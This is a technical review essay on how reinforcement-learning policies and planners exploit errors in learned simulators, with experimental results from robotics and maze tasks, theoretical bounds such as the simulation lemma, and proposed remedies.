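In the most successful case, Li, Krause and Hutter (*Robotic World Model*, 2025) trained walking policies for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, and Unitree G1, a humanoid, inside a learned simulator, with imagined rollouts of more than a hundred steps. Early in training, the predicted rewards exceeded the real ones, which Li and colleagues attribute to the policy exploiting small optimistic errors. The two converged as training continued, and the policies walked on the physical robots without further training.

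This exploitation was mild and corrected itself, but the conditions were favourable. Li and colleagues had first trained the simulator on six million transitions from a physics engine, and they kept adding data from the current policy. They report that training from scratch remains difficult because policies can exploit the simulator's inaccuracies. They also tried a method that differentiates through the simulator, but it produced chaotic movements and never converged. They attribute this to inaccurate gradients, because a robot's behaviour changes abruptly whenever a foot touches the ground. This failure therefore looks more like an optimisation failure than exploitation.

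In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) rebuilt the ANYmal simulator and trained it on much less data, the 200 seconds of walking that its developers had released. Policies trained in three of the rebuilt simulators had imagined returns of 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79. All three fell in every one of 80 test episodes in a separate physics engine. A policy trained in the developers' own simulator had an imagined return of only 2.07 and fell in 10 per cent of episodes, although two other policies trained there fell in 37 per cent on average.

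The released recordings contain no falls, and in the rebuilt simulators at most 0.2 per cent of imagined episodes ended in one. The failed policies had also moved into situations 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than those the developers' policy visits. Singh calls this exploitation, and the evidence supports that, though it is uncertain how much of the failure exploitation explains. Some falls may happen because Singh's hand-built physics engine differs from the one that produced the recordings. But the developers' policy fell only once in 80 episodes in Singh's engine, so that difference is unlikely to explain why a policy falls every time.

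Singh's next experiment is the most direct evidence here that ordinary validation can fail. Brief training of the developers' simulator on data from the test physics produced 18 modified copies. All 18 predicted held-out walking better than the original, both one step and eight steps ahead, but 13 of them produced policies that failed to walk. Choosing the three copies with the lowest error at either distance would have selected only failures. This shows that a lower prediction error can accompany a worse policy, though it doesn't prove that the failing policies exploited errors.

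A different check worked better. Singh ran the developers' policy, which was already known to walk, inside each simulator and measured how well it followed its commands. The resulting ranking correlated at about 0.8 with how well newly trained policies walked in the physics engine. However, all the simulators descended from the same original, and the check requires a working policy, which a team building its first simulator may not have. Without one, the failure can be hard to detect. In *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026), a policy for a ten-hero battle game learned to stop fighting, and none of the researchers' measurements inside the learned model revealed the problem.

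Singh also found that an uncertainty penalty can backfire. In one simulator, trained on six million new transitions, the penalty outweighed any reward for walking. The policy learned to end each imagined episode as soon as possible, and the average episode shrank from 228 steps to 1. Singh attributes part of that simulator's weakness to mistakes in its training. Still, the policy was maximising the penalised return, which shows that an optimiser can do so without learning the task.

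### Rewards that exist only in imagination

The errors described so far mostly concern movement. DreamerV3, a widely used system that trains its policy on imagined rollouts, also learns to predict reward. Khassanov (2026), in *When the World Model Lies*, tested it on AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged body must find its way through a maze. In the sparse version, reward is so rare that the system receives almost none in its real experience.

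After 500,000 steps, the average imagined reward was 1.50, compared with 0.030 in the recorded experience. The policy's return in real tests was below 0.05. In a version of the maze with frequent reward, the gap between imagined and recorded reward stayed below 0.05. This suggests the reward predictor was inaccurate because it had few real rewards to learn from.

The fiftyfold ratio is less informative than it looks, because it was already 50 after 100,000 steps, when the averages were 0.10 and 0.002. The absolute gap grew from about 0.1 to about 1.5. The recorded experience includes the actions of older policies, so it doesn't directly measure the current one, though the low test return also suggests that the current policy earns little reward. Exploitation is the most likely explanation, because the policy trains on the predicted rewards and their average kept rising while the agent achieved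 almost nothing. But a predictor whose outputs drifted upwards in every state would produce similar numbers even if the policy weren't exploiting it. Scoring a fixed set of states throughout training would help to distinguish drift from exploitation.

Khassanov also proposes a drop in KL divergence as an early warning. The divergence here measures how far the model's predictions differ from what it infers after seeing the next observation. It fell about 50,000 steps before the gap appeared, and the two had a correlation of −0.91. But in the published figures, the divergence falls and the gap rises steadily from the start. Any two such trends correlate strongly, so the warning needs to be tested on runs where exploitation does not always appear.

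### Inaccuracy without exploitation

Other recent measurements show serious errors with no sign that a policy benefited from them. *Imagined Rollouts are Kinematic, Not Dynamic* (2026) examined DreamerV3 on a simulated two-legged walker. The model's imagined movements violated a test of physical consistency about 180 times as strongly as real ones over 16 steps, and about 30 times over 64. These figures don't measure whether the errors raised the imagined return. *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) gave a real and an imagined walker the same actions, and the imagined one fell while the real one kept walking. That error makes the policy look worse than it is, as the imaginary wall in the maze did.

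Errors in the value function can also inflate a predicted return. Many planners simulate only a few steps and use this separate network to estimate all the reward after that. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) found that these estimates stayed too high in TD-MPC, a family of planners for continuous control. The planner collects the training data, but the value function evaluates a learned policy that acts differently, so it often estimates the value of actions that are missing from the data. A more accurate simulator of the robot's movements would not remove that mismatch.

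## Why does optimisation find the errors that favour it?

In most of the failures above, the imagined return exceeded the real one. This bias comes from the search, which compares many policies or plans by their imagined returns and keeps the one with the highest. Training does not bias the simulator in the agent's favour, because the squared error penalises overestimates and underestimates equally.

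### Picking the best of many estimates

Suppose an agent compares several plans that all have a true value of 0. The simulator's estimate of each plan's value has a random error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Any single estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, but the agent chooses the plan with the highest estimate, which is usually too high. The chosen plan's estimate averages 0.85 with three plans, about 1.5 with 10, about 2.5 with 100 and about 3.2 with 1,000.

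Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, while studying business decisions. The curse weakens when the options' true values differ, because a good option can then win on merit, but it weakens slowly. Suppose the true values of three options are spaced 1 apart. The chosen option is then the best one 73 per cent of the time, but its true value still falls short of its estimate by 0.54 on average. At a spacing of 3, the shortfall drops to 0.07. The original paper gave the shortfall at a spacing of 1 as 0.22, an error that Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected and traced to a faulty simulation.

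Running a plan through the simulator repeatedly averages out random noise in the rollouts, but not the simulator's own errors, which are the same in every run. Once a plan scores well because of an error, the search varies that plan to produce its next candidates, and many of them benefit from the same error.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured this effect by carrying out the current plan after every round of planning. Their simulators worked from camera images, and their planner, CEM, sampled 300 action sequences in each round and kept the 30 with the lowest predicted cost. On Wall, where the agent has to get through a door between two rooms, the success rate peaked at 56 per cent after 11 rounds. It fell to 39 per cent after 30 rounds and 28 per cent after 60, although the predicted cost kept falling over the standard 30 rounds.

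They also took pairs of candidate plans and compared the predicted difference in cost with the true one. On average, 85 per cent of the predicted difference was real at round 10, but only 44 per cent was at round 20. The optimizer's curse would lead us to expect this. Early on, the candidates include many bad plans, which even a flawed simulator can reject. Later, the remaining plans are similar, so the simulator's errors account for more of the ranking.

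Avoiding gradients does not guarantee that a planner won't exploit the simulator's errors. Like Agrawal and colleagues, Tian and colleagues found no problem with CEM on PointMaze. But they tested 13 combinations of simulator, task and planner, and in seven of them the final plan failed on 14 to 68 per cent of the problems that an earlier round had solved. In the other six, the figure was at most 8 per cent.

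### Leaving the data behind

Learned simulators are more accurate in some places than in others, which makes the selection effect worse. Suppose that all 100 plans are again worth 0, but 90 stay close to the training data, where the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.5, and ten go somewhere unfamiliar, where the standard deviation is 2. On average, the best familiar plan looks worth about 1.2 and the best unfamiliar one about 3.1, so the agent picks an unfamiliar plan about 95 per cent of the time.

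Smith and Winkler proposed correcting estimates with Bayesian methods, which pull each estimate towards the value expected beforehand, and pull less reliable estimates harder. If true values vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, an estimate of 3 for an unfamiliar plan might shrink to 0.6, while an estimate of 1 for a familiar plan shrinks to 0.8, so the familiar plan ranks higher. The correction depends on knowing how unreliable each estimate is. For a neural network, this unreliability must also be estimated, and that estimate may be wrong for the same unfamiliar plans.

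Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. Some shift is unavoidable here, because a better policy must act differently from earlier ones. For example, a simulated runner that gets faster reaches speeds that are missing from recordings of slow running. Kurutach and colleagues point out that regularisation, a standard way of discouraging overfitting, fails here because it helps only with examples like those already recorded. Testing on held-out data has the same limitation.

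A simulator that is badly wrong in only 1 per cent of the recorded states looks 99 per cent accurate, but if the new policy spends half its time in those states, the simulator is wrong half the time. Distribution shift alone doesn't explain why the errors favour the policy, because a policy that drifted away from the data at random would meet errors that lower its simulated return as well as errors that raise it. Optimisation selects policies with high simulated returns, so it keeps the ones that benefit from errors.

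The simulator's own predictions may not reveal the unfamiliarity. In experiments by Tian and colleagues, the simulator's predicted final state for a failed plan usually looked ordinary. On Wall, it was as close to the training data as a real camera frame in all but one case. This is expected, since the planner had searched for plans whose predicted ending looked like the goal. The researchers tried to separate failed plans from successful ones by how unusual the predictions were, and their best score was 0.63 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

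Restricting the planner to actions within the range of the training data only partly solved the problem. On Wall, it cut the share of solved problems that the final plan lost from 52 to 37 per cent. On Cube, in which a robot arm moves a cube, the share stayed at 16 per cent because nearly all the actions were already within that range. The simulator's errors on Cube occurred when familiar actions were combined in unfamiliar ways.

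### Small changes with large false effects

Boney and colleagues compared planning to an adversarial attack. Tian and colleagues illustrate the comparison with an adversarial example, a mosaic of coloured blocks that they adjusted until an image classifier labelled it a tabby cat with a probability of 0.99. A planner similarly adjusts actions to get a high predicted return.

Gradients make this kind of search efficient because they show how to combine many small errors. A 25-step plan for a robot with six joints contains 150 numbers. Suppose changing any of them by 1 shifts the error in the predicted return by 0.1, up for some numbers and down for others. If the planner changes each number by 0.05 in a random direction, most of the effects cancel and the error typically shifts by about 0.06. If it follows the gradient instead, every change increases the error, for a total of 0.75, about 12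 times as much. This advantage grows with the square root of the number of inputs, so plans with many steps for robots with many joints are especially vulnerable.

One response is to withhold some of the gradients. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) describes a planner that adjusts the intermediate states of a plan as well as its actions. Learned simulators can be very sensitive to small changes in the state they receive, so the planner uses the simulator's gradient with respect to the action but not the state. This stops the planner from exploiting errors through the state gradient, but it can still exploit errors in the predicted effects of actions.

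The comparison with adversarial examples has limits. The best-known adversarial images differ from a normal photograph by changes too small to see, whereas a planner can propose something entirely strange. The errors behind a failed plan can also be large and simple. Tian and colleagues traced the failures on Wall to a fault in the training data. In the camera frames, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions changed by only one. The simulator learned both and predicted only half the true change in position for each action. In the failing plans, the planner exploited this error by choosing actions that were too large.

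Unlike an image, a plan can also be checked by comparing its actions with its predicted states. Tian and colleagues trained a small network on real recordings to infer the total action between two successive states. They then applied it to each plan's predicted states and penalised plans whose actions didn't match the inferred ones. With this penalty, success on Wall after 30 rounds rose from 39 to 76 per cent, but it fell to 65 per cent when they doubled the number of rounds. A longer search may therefore find plans that pass the check and still fail.

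### Why average accuracy is a poor guide

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, studied how closely a simulator's accuracy is related to the reward it helps an agent earn. They trained 1,000 simulators for cartpole, the task of balancing a pole on a cart, and 2,400 for the half-cheetah runner. They scored each simulator by its log-likelihood, which is higher when the simulator gives more probability to what really happened. They then measured the reward an agent earned by planning with that simulator. The table gives the correlation between log-likelihood and reward, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 is no linear relationship.

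| Data used to score the simulators | Cartpole | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Runs by an expert agent | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| Runs by an agent that was still learning | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Samples from across all states and actions | −0.06 | 0.19 |

For cartpole, the simulator's accuracy on an expert's runs predicted reward fairly well, but its accuracy across the whole range of states didn't, plausibly because an agent that balances the pole well never visits most of those states. The half-cheetah results differ, so the table gives no simple rule for choosing test data. The timing of training also matters. In one cartpole experiment, the agent's reward peaked and then declined while the simulator's error on held-out data was still slowly falling.

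Lambert and colleagues then made a bad simulator on purpose. They started from a cartpole simulator with which the agent earned a reward of 176, and adjusted only its last layer, about 1 per cent of its weights. They searched for weights that would lower the agent's reward, with a large penalty for any loss of predictive accuracy. The reward fell to 98, while the log-likelihood improved slightly. Ordinary training does not aim to lower the reward and may rarely produce such a simulator, but an accuracy score could not rule one out. None of these results is direct evidence of exploitation, since an error that hides a good plan also lowers the reward.

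One remedy is to train the simulator most heavily where accuracy matters. Lambert and colleagues gave each training example a weight that shrank with its distance from the best path through the task. This helped when data were scarce, but it requires knowing the best path in advance. Training only on points very close to that path made the agent worse, because randomness in its planner led it off the path, where the simulator was unreliable.

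In *Mismatched No More*, Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues trained the simulator and the policy towards a single goal. A third network learns to tell real transitions from simulated ones, and the policy loses reward for transitions that look fake. This penalty counteracted the simulator's errors in small test problems. But in larger continuous-control tasks, where the agent could keep collecting data, it lowered performance, so they left it out. The penalty probably did so because an agent that avoids doubtful predictions doesn't test them, the same problem that held back Boney and colleagues' agents.

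### When acting on an error repairs it

In the maze experiments described earlier, the agent discovered an optimistic error but never a pessimistic one. In Sutton's original 1990 results, Dyna-Q reliably found the detour within about 800 steps, averaged over 50 runs, after a barrier closed the short path. Another version of Dyna, which stored its policy separately from its value estimates, earned almost nothing in the 2,000 steps after the same barrier appeared. So an agent may discover an optimistic error without recovering from it.

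When a shortcut opened instead, only a version called Dyna-Q+ found it. During its simulated practice, this agent receives a bonus for actions it hasn't tried recently. If the simulator predicts a reward of r for an action last tried n steps ago, the agent learns as though the reward were

r + ε√n,

where ε is a small constant. The bonus keeps growing until the agent tries the action again. This has a price: before the shortcut opened, Dyna-Q+ earned slightly less than it could have, because it kept checking routes that hadn't changed. In a maze that never changes, it eventually does worse than the version without a bonus.

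### Optimism on purpose

Some methods make the simulator optimistic wherever it lacks data. *R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) starts with a table in which every action in every state leads to an imaginary state that gives the highest possible reward forever. The agent plans as if the table were true. Once it has tried an action in a state often enough, it replaces that entry with the frequencies it observed and plans again. Its best plan either uses only familiar entries, so that the return is close to what the table predicts, or has a good chance of reaching an unfamiliar entry and giving the agent new data. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that the agent gets close to the best achievable reward in a number of steps polynomial in the size of the problem.

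In the maze with the imaginary passage, R-max would also walk into the wall. But it would do the same at every untested wall that a promising route might cross, ruling out each one as a passage. It also can't overlook a real passage for lack of data, because it assumes that anything untested gives the highest possible reward. A neural network might overlook one, since it generalises from other squares and may wrongly predict a wall.

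A table is useless for a robot whose joints can take any angle. Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020), in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning*, adapted the idea with a method called H-UCRL. Their simulator is a group of five neural networks, which together give an average prediction μ for the next state and a measure of uncertainty σ. The planner chooses an action a and also an imaginary control η, between −1 and 1 for each number in the state. The simulated next state is

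s′ = μ(s, a) + β σ(s, a) η,

where β sets how far the planner may depart from the average. Where the data leave the outcome open, the planner can pick the outcome it likes best. In the real environment the agent carries out only the action, and the result is evidence on whether the hope was justified.

Curi and colleagues tested this on a simulated pendulum task that gives reward only near the upright position and penalises effort. Every method learned to swing the pendulum up when there was no penalty, but only H-UCRL, the optimistic method, did so with the largest penalty. The standard method averages over its uncertainty, so the expected reward from a swing that might work was too small to outweigh the penalty, and the agent left the pendulum hanging. It therefore never collected the data that would have shown that the swing could work. H-UCRL also learned faster on the half-cheetah, but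 all the methods did equally well on two robot-arm tasks with frequent reward, so optimism helps most when reward is rare and actions are heavily penalised.

### What self-correction needs

The agent must be able to return to the real environment for new data, which rules out learning from a fixed dataset. It must also be able to recover from its failures. Brafman and Tennenholtz describe a state where one action is right and every other action leads somewhere bad. The agent can learn the right action only if it can visit that state many times, so their results are mainly of interest in environments where every state remains reachable. The simulated pendulum returned to its starting position after each episode, whatever had happened, but a real robot may break.

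The new data must also be correct, and the simulator must be able to learn from them. Tian and colleagues trained the simulator for Wall further on the original, faulty position labels. The planner then solved 42 per cent of 50 problems, compared with 84 per cent after the same training with corrected labels. H-UCRL requires the true outcome to lie within the simulator's range of possible outcomes, and Curi and colleagues note that neural networks don't generally meet this condition without recalibration. A network that is too small or too smooth to represent a wall in a particular place might keep predicting a passage there, however often the agent hits the wall.

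Real experience can't correct some simulator errors. *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* (Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that estimate how much reward each state leads to. When such an agent practises in its simulator, it updates its estimate for a real state using its estimate for the predicted next state. If the simulator predicts a state that can't occur, the agent never visits it, so the value it assigns to that state remains arbitrary. The agent may then head for a real state only because it seems to lead to the impossible one.

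Retraining the simulator removes the problem only if the simulator stops predicting the impossible state. Aminmansour and colleagues instead ran the simulator backwards from states the agent had visited, to predict which earlier states and actions could have led there. Each value update then uses the value of a real state, which real experience can correct. In a test environment built to provoke the problem, the three other variants of Dyna they tried failed with an imperfect simulator, but the backward method did not. They found the same pattern in three standard tasks.

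## Can exploitation be ruled out in theory?

An experiment can show that a policy exploits a simulator, but only a proof can show that no policy would. Theorists have proved limits on how far simulated and real returns can differ, but these limits are weak when distant rewards matter. A 2026 theorem shows that almost any imperfect simulator ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order, although a search may never come across such a pair.

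### The simulation lemma

Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, proved that if the real environment has a finite number of states, a simulator close enough to it gives every policy nearly the right return. They called this result the simulation lemma. The guarantee has to hold for every policy because the designer can't know in advance which one the search will choose.

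Later versions measure the simulator's error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the simulator and the environment give to any set of next states. The distance is 0 for a perfect prediction and 1 when the two have no outcome in common. Let δ be the largest distance for any state and action, and h the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). If all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the simulator predicts them correctly, the gap between imagined and real return is at most

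δh(h − 1).

No return can exceed h, so this bound is useless once δ(h − 1) reaches 1. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, traced the problem to the usual proof, which adds another δ of misplaced probability at every step. After enough steps, the total is more than all the probability there is. They instead tracked how much probability the simulator and the environment still place on the same states. After t steps this is at least (1 − δ)ᵗ, which leads to a smaller bound:

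B = h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ).

The table compares the two for a simulator with a δ of 0.01.

| Effective horizon | Highest possible return | Original bound on the gap | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

The second bound is the best possible if δ is all we know about the simulator. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step for standing on a platform. The simulator predicts that the robot will stand there forever, but in reality it falls off with probability δ at each step and earns nothing afterwards. The gap is then exactly B. Lobel and Parr use the reverse of this example, in which the simulator is pessimistic.

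What a designer loses by trusting the simulator is a slightly different quantity. Let π* be the best policy in the real environment and π̂ the best in the simulator. Since π̂ has at least as high an imagined return as π*,

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ Δ(π̂) − Δ(π*),

where Δ is again the imagined return minus the real one. The loss can come from overestimating the chosen policy, which is exploitation, or from underestimating the best one. Each contributes at most B, so the loss is at most 2B. For a δ of 0.01, that is about 1.7 out of a possible 10 at a horizon of 10, but 99.5 out of a possible 100 at a horizon of 100.

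The lemma also depends on the simulator's worst prediction. The earlier maze simulator was completely wrong about only one move, the one through the wall, but that makes its δ equal to 1, and the bound allows a gap of 9 out of a possible 10. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, prove bounds that use the average error on the training data instead. But they multiply that error by a constant κ, chosen so that no policy makes any move more than κ times as often as it occurs in the data. If a policy can make a move that never occurs in the data, such as walking into that stretch of wall, no finite κ is large enough, and the bounds guarantee nothing.

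Kearns and Singh dealt with missing data by counting visits. Their algorithm, E³, plans in a reduced simulator that includes only states where the agent has tried every action many times. Any move out of these states leads to an imaginary state where the reward is always zero. With high probability, a plan's return in this simulator is therefore at most slightly higher than its real return, so the planner has almost nothing to exploit. If these states offer no good plan, the agent tries to reach a state outside them.

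Theory can rule out exploitation given enough data, at least in a small enough environment. In the proof, the number of visits each state needs grows with the fourth power of the number of states, so doubling the number of states multiplies the visits needed per state by 16.

### Policies in the wrong order

A simulator can get every return wrong and still be harmless. If it halves them all, the best policy remains the best. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore defines exploitation by the order in which the simulator ranks policies. A simulator is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

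J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π).

In the maze, π is the route around the wall and π′ is the route through it, which ranks higher only in the simulator. The definition also covers the opposite error, where the simulator has a wall across a real passage. The shortcut through that passage then ranks below the detour in the simulator, although no policy exploits the error in the usual sense.

By the main theorem, a simulator is exploitable unless it is trivial or equivalent, or the real returns are all the same. A simulator is trivial if it gives every policy under consideration the same return, and equivalent if it ranks every pair of policies as the real environment does, including ties. The theorem holds for every set of policies that contains an open subset, meaning some policy together with all sufficiently small changes to its action probabilities.

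In the proof, a policy is a point whose coordinates are its action probabilities. At each point, one arrow (the gradient) shows the direction in which real return rises fastest, and another shows the same for imagined return. Unless the two arrows point in exactly the same direction, some small step raises one return and lowers the other, so the policies before and after that step are a misranked pair.

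A change to the policy can raise real return and lower imagined return even when the gradients of the two returns point in nearly the same direction. Suppose that both returns rise by 1 per unit of the first coordinate, and that imagined return also rises by 0.1 per unit of the second, while real return doesn't depend on it. The gradients are less than six degrees apart, but a step of 0.01 in the first coordinate and −0.11 in the second raises real return by 0.01 and lowers imagined return by 0.001.

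Exploitation can be ruled out only if, at every policy, the simulated and real returns increase fastest in the same direction. In a finite environment, a policy's return is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, so if these directions match throughout even a small region, they match everywhere. The simulator then ranks all policies correctly. The argument doesn't depend on why the two returns differ, so it also applies to reward hacking, where the flaw is in the reward function.

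The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. By definition, a simulator that isn't equivalent gets some comparison wrong, either by reversing the order or by confusing a tie with a difference. The theorem adds that at least one of these mistakes must be a reversal. This matters in practice because equivalence is so demanding. To achieve it, a simulator fitted to limited data would have to match the direction of the real gradient exactly for every policy.

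The theorem still holds when the search is limited to all policies within a fixed margin of the best, however small the margin, or to policies that nearly always choose the same action in a given state. But if every policy in the set has a real return within 0.1 of the best, choosing the wrong one lowers the real return by at most 0.1. The theorem gives no minimum size for the reversal, so it doesn't establish whether the mistake would be harmless or disastrous.

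It also doesn't apply to a finite list of policies, such as ten candidate controllers. The paper found no general guarantee for such lists, but the simulation lemma provides one when the simulator is accurate enough. If the real returns of two controllers differ by more than 2B, the simulator will rank them correctly.

### How far ahead is it safe to plan?

To set aside small reversals, the paper introduces a tolerance ε. A simulator is ε-exploitable if some pair of policies satisfies

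J(π) − J(π′) > ε and Ĵ(π′) − Ĵ(π) > ε.

For such a pair, the gaps between imagined and real return must add up to more than 2ε, so at least one of them exceeds ε. This can't happen while Lobel and Parr's bound B is at most ε. Solving B = ε for the effective horizon gives the longest horizon that is guaranteed to be safe:

H(ε, δ) = ½ [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

With rewards between 0 and 1 and a tolerance of 1, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. An error δ of 0.01 allows an effective horizon of 11, and an error of 0.0001 allows 101. The common discount factor of 0.99 gives a horizon of 100, so this guarantee requires the error in the simulator's worst prediction to be no more than about 0.0001.

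The limit is exact. Suppose the robot on the platform can press one of two buttons at each step. In reality, the left button is safe and the right one knocks the robot off with a probability of 0.01, but the simulator swaps their effects. At a horizon of 11, always pressing the safe button is worth 11 and always pressing the other is worth 10, so the simulator reverses a difference of exactly 1. At any longer horizon, the difference is larger.

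The required accuracy rises steeply partly because the tolerance stays fixed while the highest possible return grows with the horizon. A tolerance of 1 is 9 per cent of the highest possible return at a horizon of 11, but only 1 per cent at 101. If the designer instead tolerates a tenth of the highest possible return, the same bound allows a horizon of about 12 for an error of 0.01 and about 1,100 for an error of 0.0001.

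"Safe" also has a limited meaning here, because a reversal counts only if both differences exceed ε. An optimiser picks the policy with the higher imagined return, even if its lead is very small. At a tolerance of 1, a policy that looks better by 0.5 but is really worse by 5 would not count as a reversal. Within the safe horizon, however, the earlier bound still limits the designer's loss to 2ε.

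In small examples, the reversals stayed below the bound. The paper tested simulators of a three-state environment at a horizon of 10. One with an error of 0.64 was exploitable up to a tolerance of 4.35, compared with a bound of 8.52. Another had a larger error, 0.81, but was exploitable only up to 0.66, compared with a bound of 8.79. A third had an error of 0.14 and produced no reversals in the family of policies tested, though the bound allowed 5.58. The size of the worst error is therefore a poor predictor of how much a policy can gain from it.

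### Does the search find the misranked pairs?

The theorem proves only that a misranked pair of policies exists, and both may be so bad that no optimiser would choose either. Experiments are needed to determine whether a search ends on a misranked policy.

Tian and colleagues provide evidence that planning reaches misranked pairs on some tasks but not on others. They examined problems that an early plan had solved but the final plan failed. In every case where they could compare the two plans, 61 on Wall and 21 on Cube, the simulator ranked the failed plan higher, so the search had reached a misranked pair. With simulators of the same design as the one for Wall, they found no such failures among 46 solved problems on PushT or 50 on PointMaze. Those simulators were presumably imperfect too, so the theorem can't explain why planning worked on one task and not on another.

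The theorem and the safe horizon also assume a finite number of states and actions, but most of the failures in robotics involve continuous ones. Total variation distance is particularly unhelpful for continuous states. If a joint will move to exactly 30 degrees and the simulator predicts exactly 30.001, the distance is 1 because the actual and predicted outcomes don't overlap, and it would also be 1 if the simulator predicted 90 degrees. At a tolerance of 1, the safe horizon is then only 2.

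Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, instead use the ordinary distance between the predicted and the true next state. They also include errors in a learned reward function. If ε_rew is the largest error in the reward and ε_dyn the largest in the next state, the gap in return is at most

h · ε_rew + h · C · ε_dyn.

The factor C depends on how much the environment and the policy magnify small differences from one step to the next. The bound holds only if this magnification, multiplied by γ, is below 1. If γ is 0.99, small differences must grow by less than about 1 per cent per step, a limit that a falling pole or a stumbling robot could easily exceed.

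Timor and colleagues checked the bound in 525 test cases, all with deterministic dynamics. It held every time, but in the median case it was about 65 times the actual gap. In a few cases the gap almost reached the bound, so a designer can't assume that the gap is much smaller than the bound. Other researchers have derived bounds for short rollouts that branch from recorded states.

### Simulators that get values right

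All these bounds take the simulator as given. Another approach is to change what the simulator learns to predict. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a simulator with limited capacity should predict only what the planner needs. Many planners work by repeated Bellman updates. Given a policy π and a function v that assigns a number to each state, the update replaces the number for state s with

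E[r + γv(s′)],

the expected reward plus the discounted average of v over the next states. A simulator is value equivalent to the real environment, for a chosen set of policies and functions, if it gives the same updates for all of them. It can still predict the wrong next state. If two squares in a maze are equally far from the goal, a planner that cares only about distance loses nothing when the simulator confuses them.

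If the function v gives the true value of each state under a policy π, and the simulator gets the Bellman update of v under π right in every state, then the imagined return of π equals its real return. If a simulator achieved this for every policy, no policy could exploit its errors. But the designer has to choose the policies and functions in advance, and the search for a better policy may reach policies outside the chosen set. Grimm and colleagues show that adding policies and functions rules out more simulators, until only a perfect one remains.

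Researchers tested value-equivalent simulators on a navigation task with four rooms, a game of catching a falling object, and pole balancing. They collected data with random actions, trained some simulators to be value equivalent and others to give the recorded transitions a high probability, then compared the resulting policies in the real environment. The value-equivalent simulators generally led to better policies, especially when simulator capacity was low. The comparison didn't measure how far imagined returns exceeded real ones, so it is only indirect evidence about exploitation.

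The principle may also explain the success of MuZero, a program that plays board games and Atari video games by planning with a learned model. But *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) found that training for value equivalence did not produce a value-equivalent model. MuZero's prediction errors grew quickly with the length of the prediction, even for the policy that had collected its data. The model also evaluated unfamiliar policies poorly, and a search for better behaviour depends on those evaluations.

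Dann and colleagues look for the policy with the largest gap between imagined and real return, rather than fixing the set of policies in advance. They treat training as a game in which one player chooses a policy to widen this gap and the other adjusts the simulator to narrow it. Nobody can test every policy in reality, so they prove that the largest gap is at most a multiple of the best return in a modified task. This task uses the real environment, but the reward at each step is the size of the simulator's error. An agent trained on it learns to go where the simulator is most wrong, and its experience becomes new training data for the simulator.

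In the experiments, this method reduced prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in the regions that mattered for control, and policies trained only in the simulator came close to the best real performance. But on a physical robot, the method would require deliberately visiting the states where the simulator is least reliable.

### Training the simulator and the policy together

Eysenbach and colleagues replace the imagined return with an objective that can't exceed the logarithm of the real return. A policy that scores highly on it must therefore do well in reality. They take the average over imagined rollouts of Σ γᵗr̃, where the adjusted reward is

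r̃ = (1 − γ) log r + log(p/q) − (1 − γ) log(1 − γ).

Here r is the original reward, which must be positive, p is the probability of the transition in the real environment, and q is its probability in the simulator. The term log(p/q) penalizes exploitation. It is −0.69 for a transition that the simulator makes twice as likely as it really is, and negative infinity for one that can't happen in reality, such as passing through a wall. The bound holds however inaccurate the simulator is, though a bad simulator may make it too low to be useful.

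Training adjusts both the simulator and the policy to raise this objective. In a random environment, the resulting simulator by design makes high-return rollouts more likely than they really are. Eysenbach and colleagues demonstrated this on a small grid where the agent drifted at random in all directions. In the learned simulator, the agent drifted towards the goal, and it learned faster than an agent trained by a standard method with a perfect simulator. Because the penalty accounted for the optimism, the objective remained below the logarithm of the real return.

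Another of their tests closely resembles the maze with the imaginary passage. They forced the simulator to make the same predictions for every square in a three-by-three block, so it gave the agent some chance of moving through obstacles. The agent tried to go through a wall and never reached the goal without the penalty, but found a way round when the penalty was added.

Nobody knows p, so Eysenbach and colleagues estimate the ratio p/q with the network trained to tell real transitions from simulated ones. The guarantee holds only if that network is as accurate as possible, and the network may well be wrong in the same unfamiliar situations as the simulator. In their larger robot tasks, they trained the policy without the penalty, so the guarantee didn't apply.

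On a simulated drawer-opening task, the simplified method still gave more accurate and stable estimates of future reward than MBPO, a widely used method that trains its simulator only to match the data. MBPO's estimates became very large, which Eysenbach and colleagues interpret as a sign of exploitation. Since the two methods differed only in how they trained the simulator, the new training objective may reduce exploitation in practice even without a guarantee.

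## Do ensembles of models prevent it?

Ensembles reduce exploitation but don't eliminate it. An ensemble is a group of simulators trained on the same data from different random starts, or on different samples of the data. If a plan scores well only because of one simulator's error, it will usually score worse in the others, so the agent can detect the problem before it tries the plan in reality. But the agent can't detect an error this way if all the simulators share it, and current simulators have many such errors.

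### Why separately trained networks disagree

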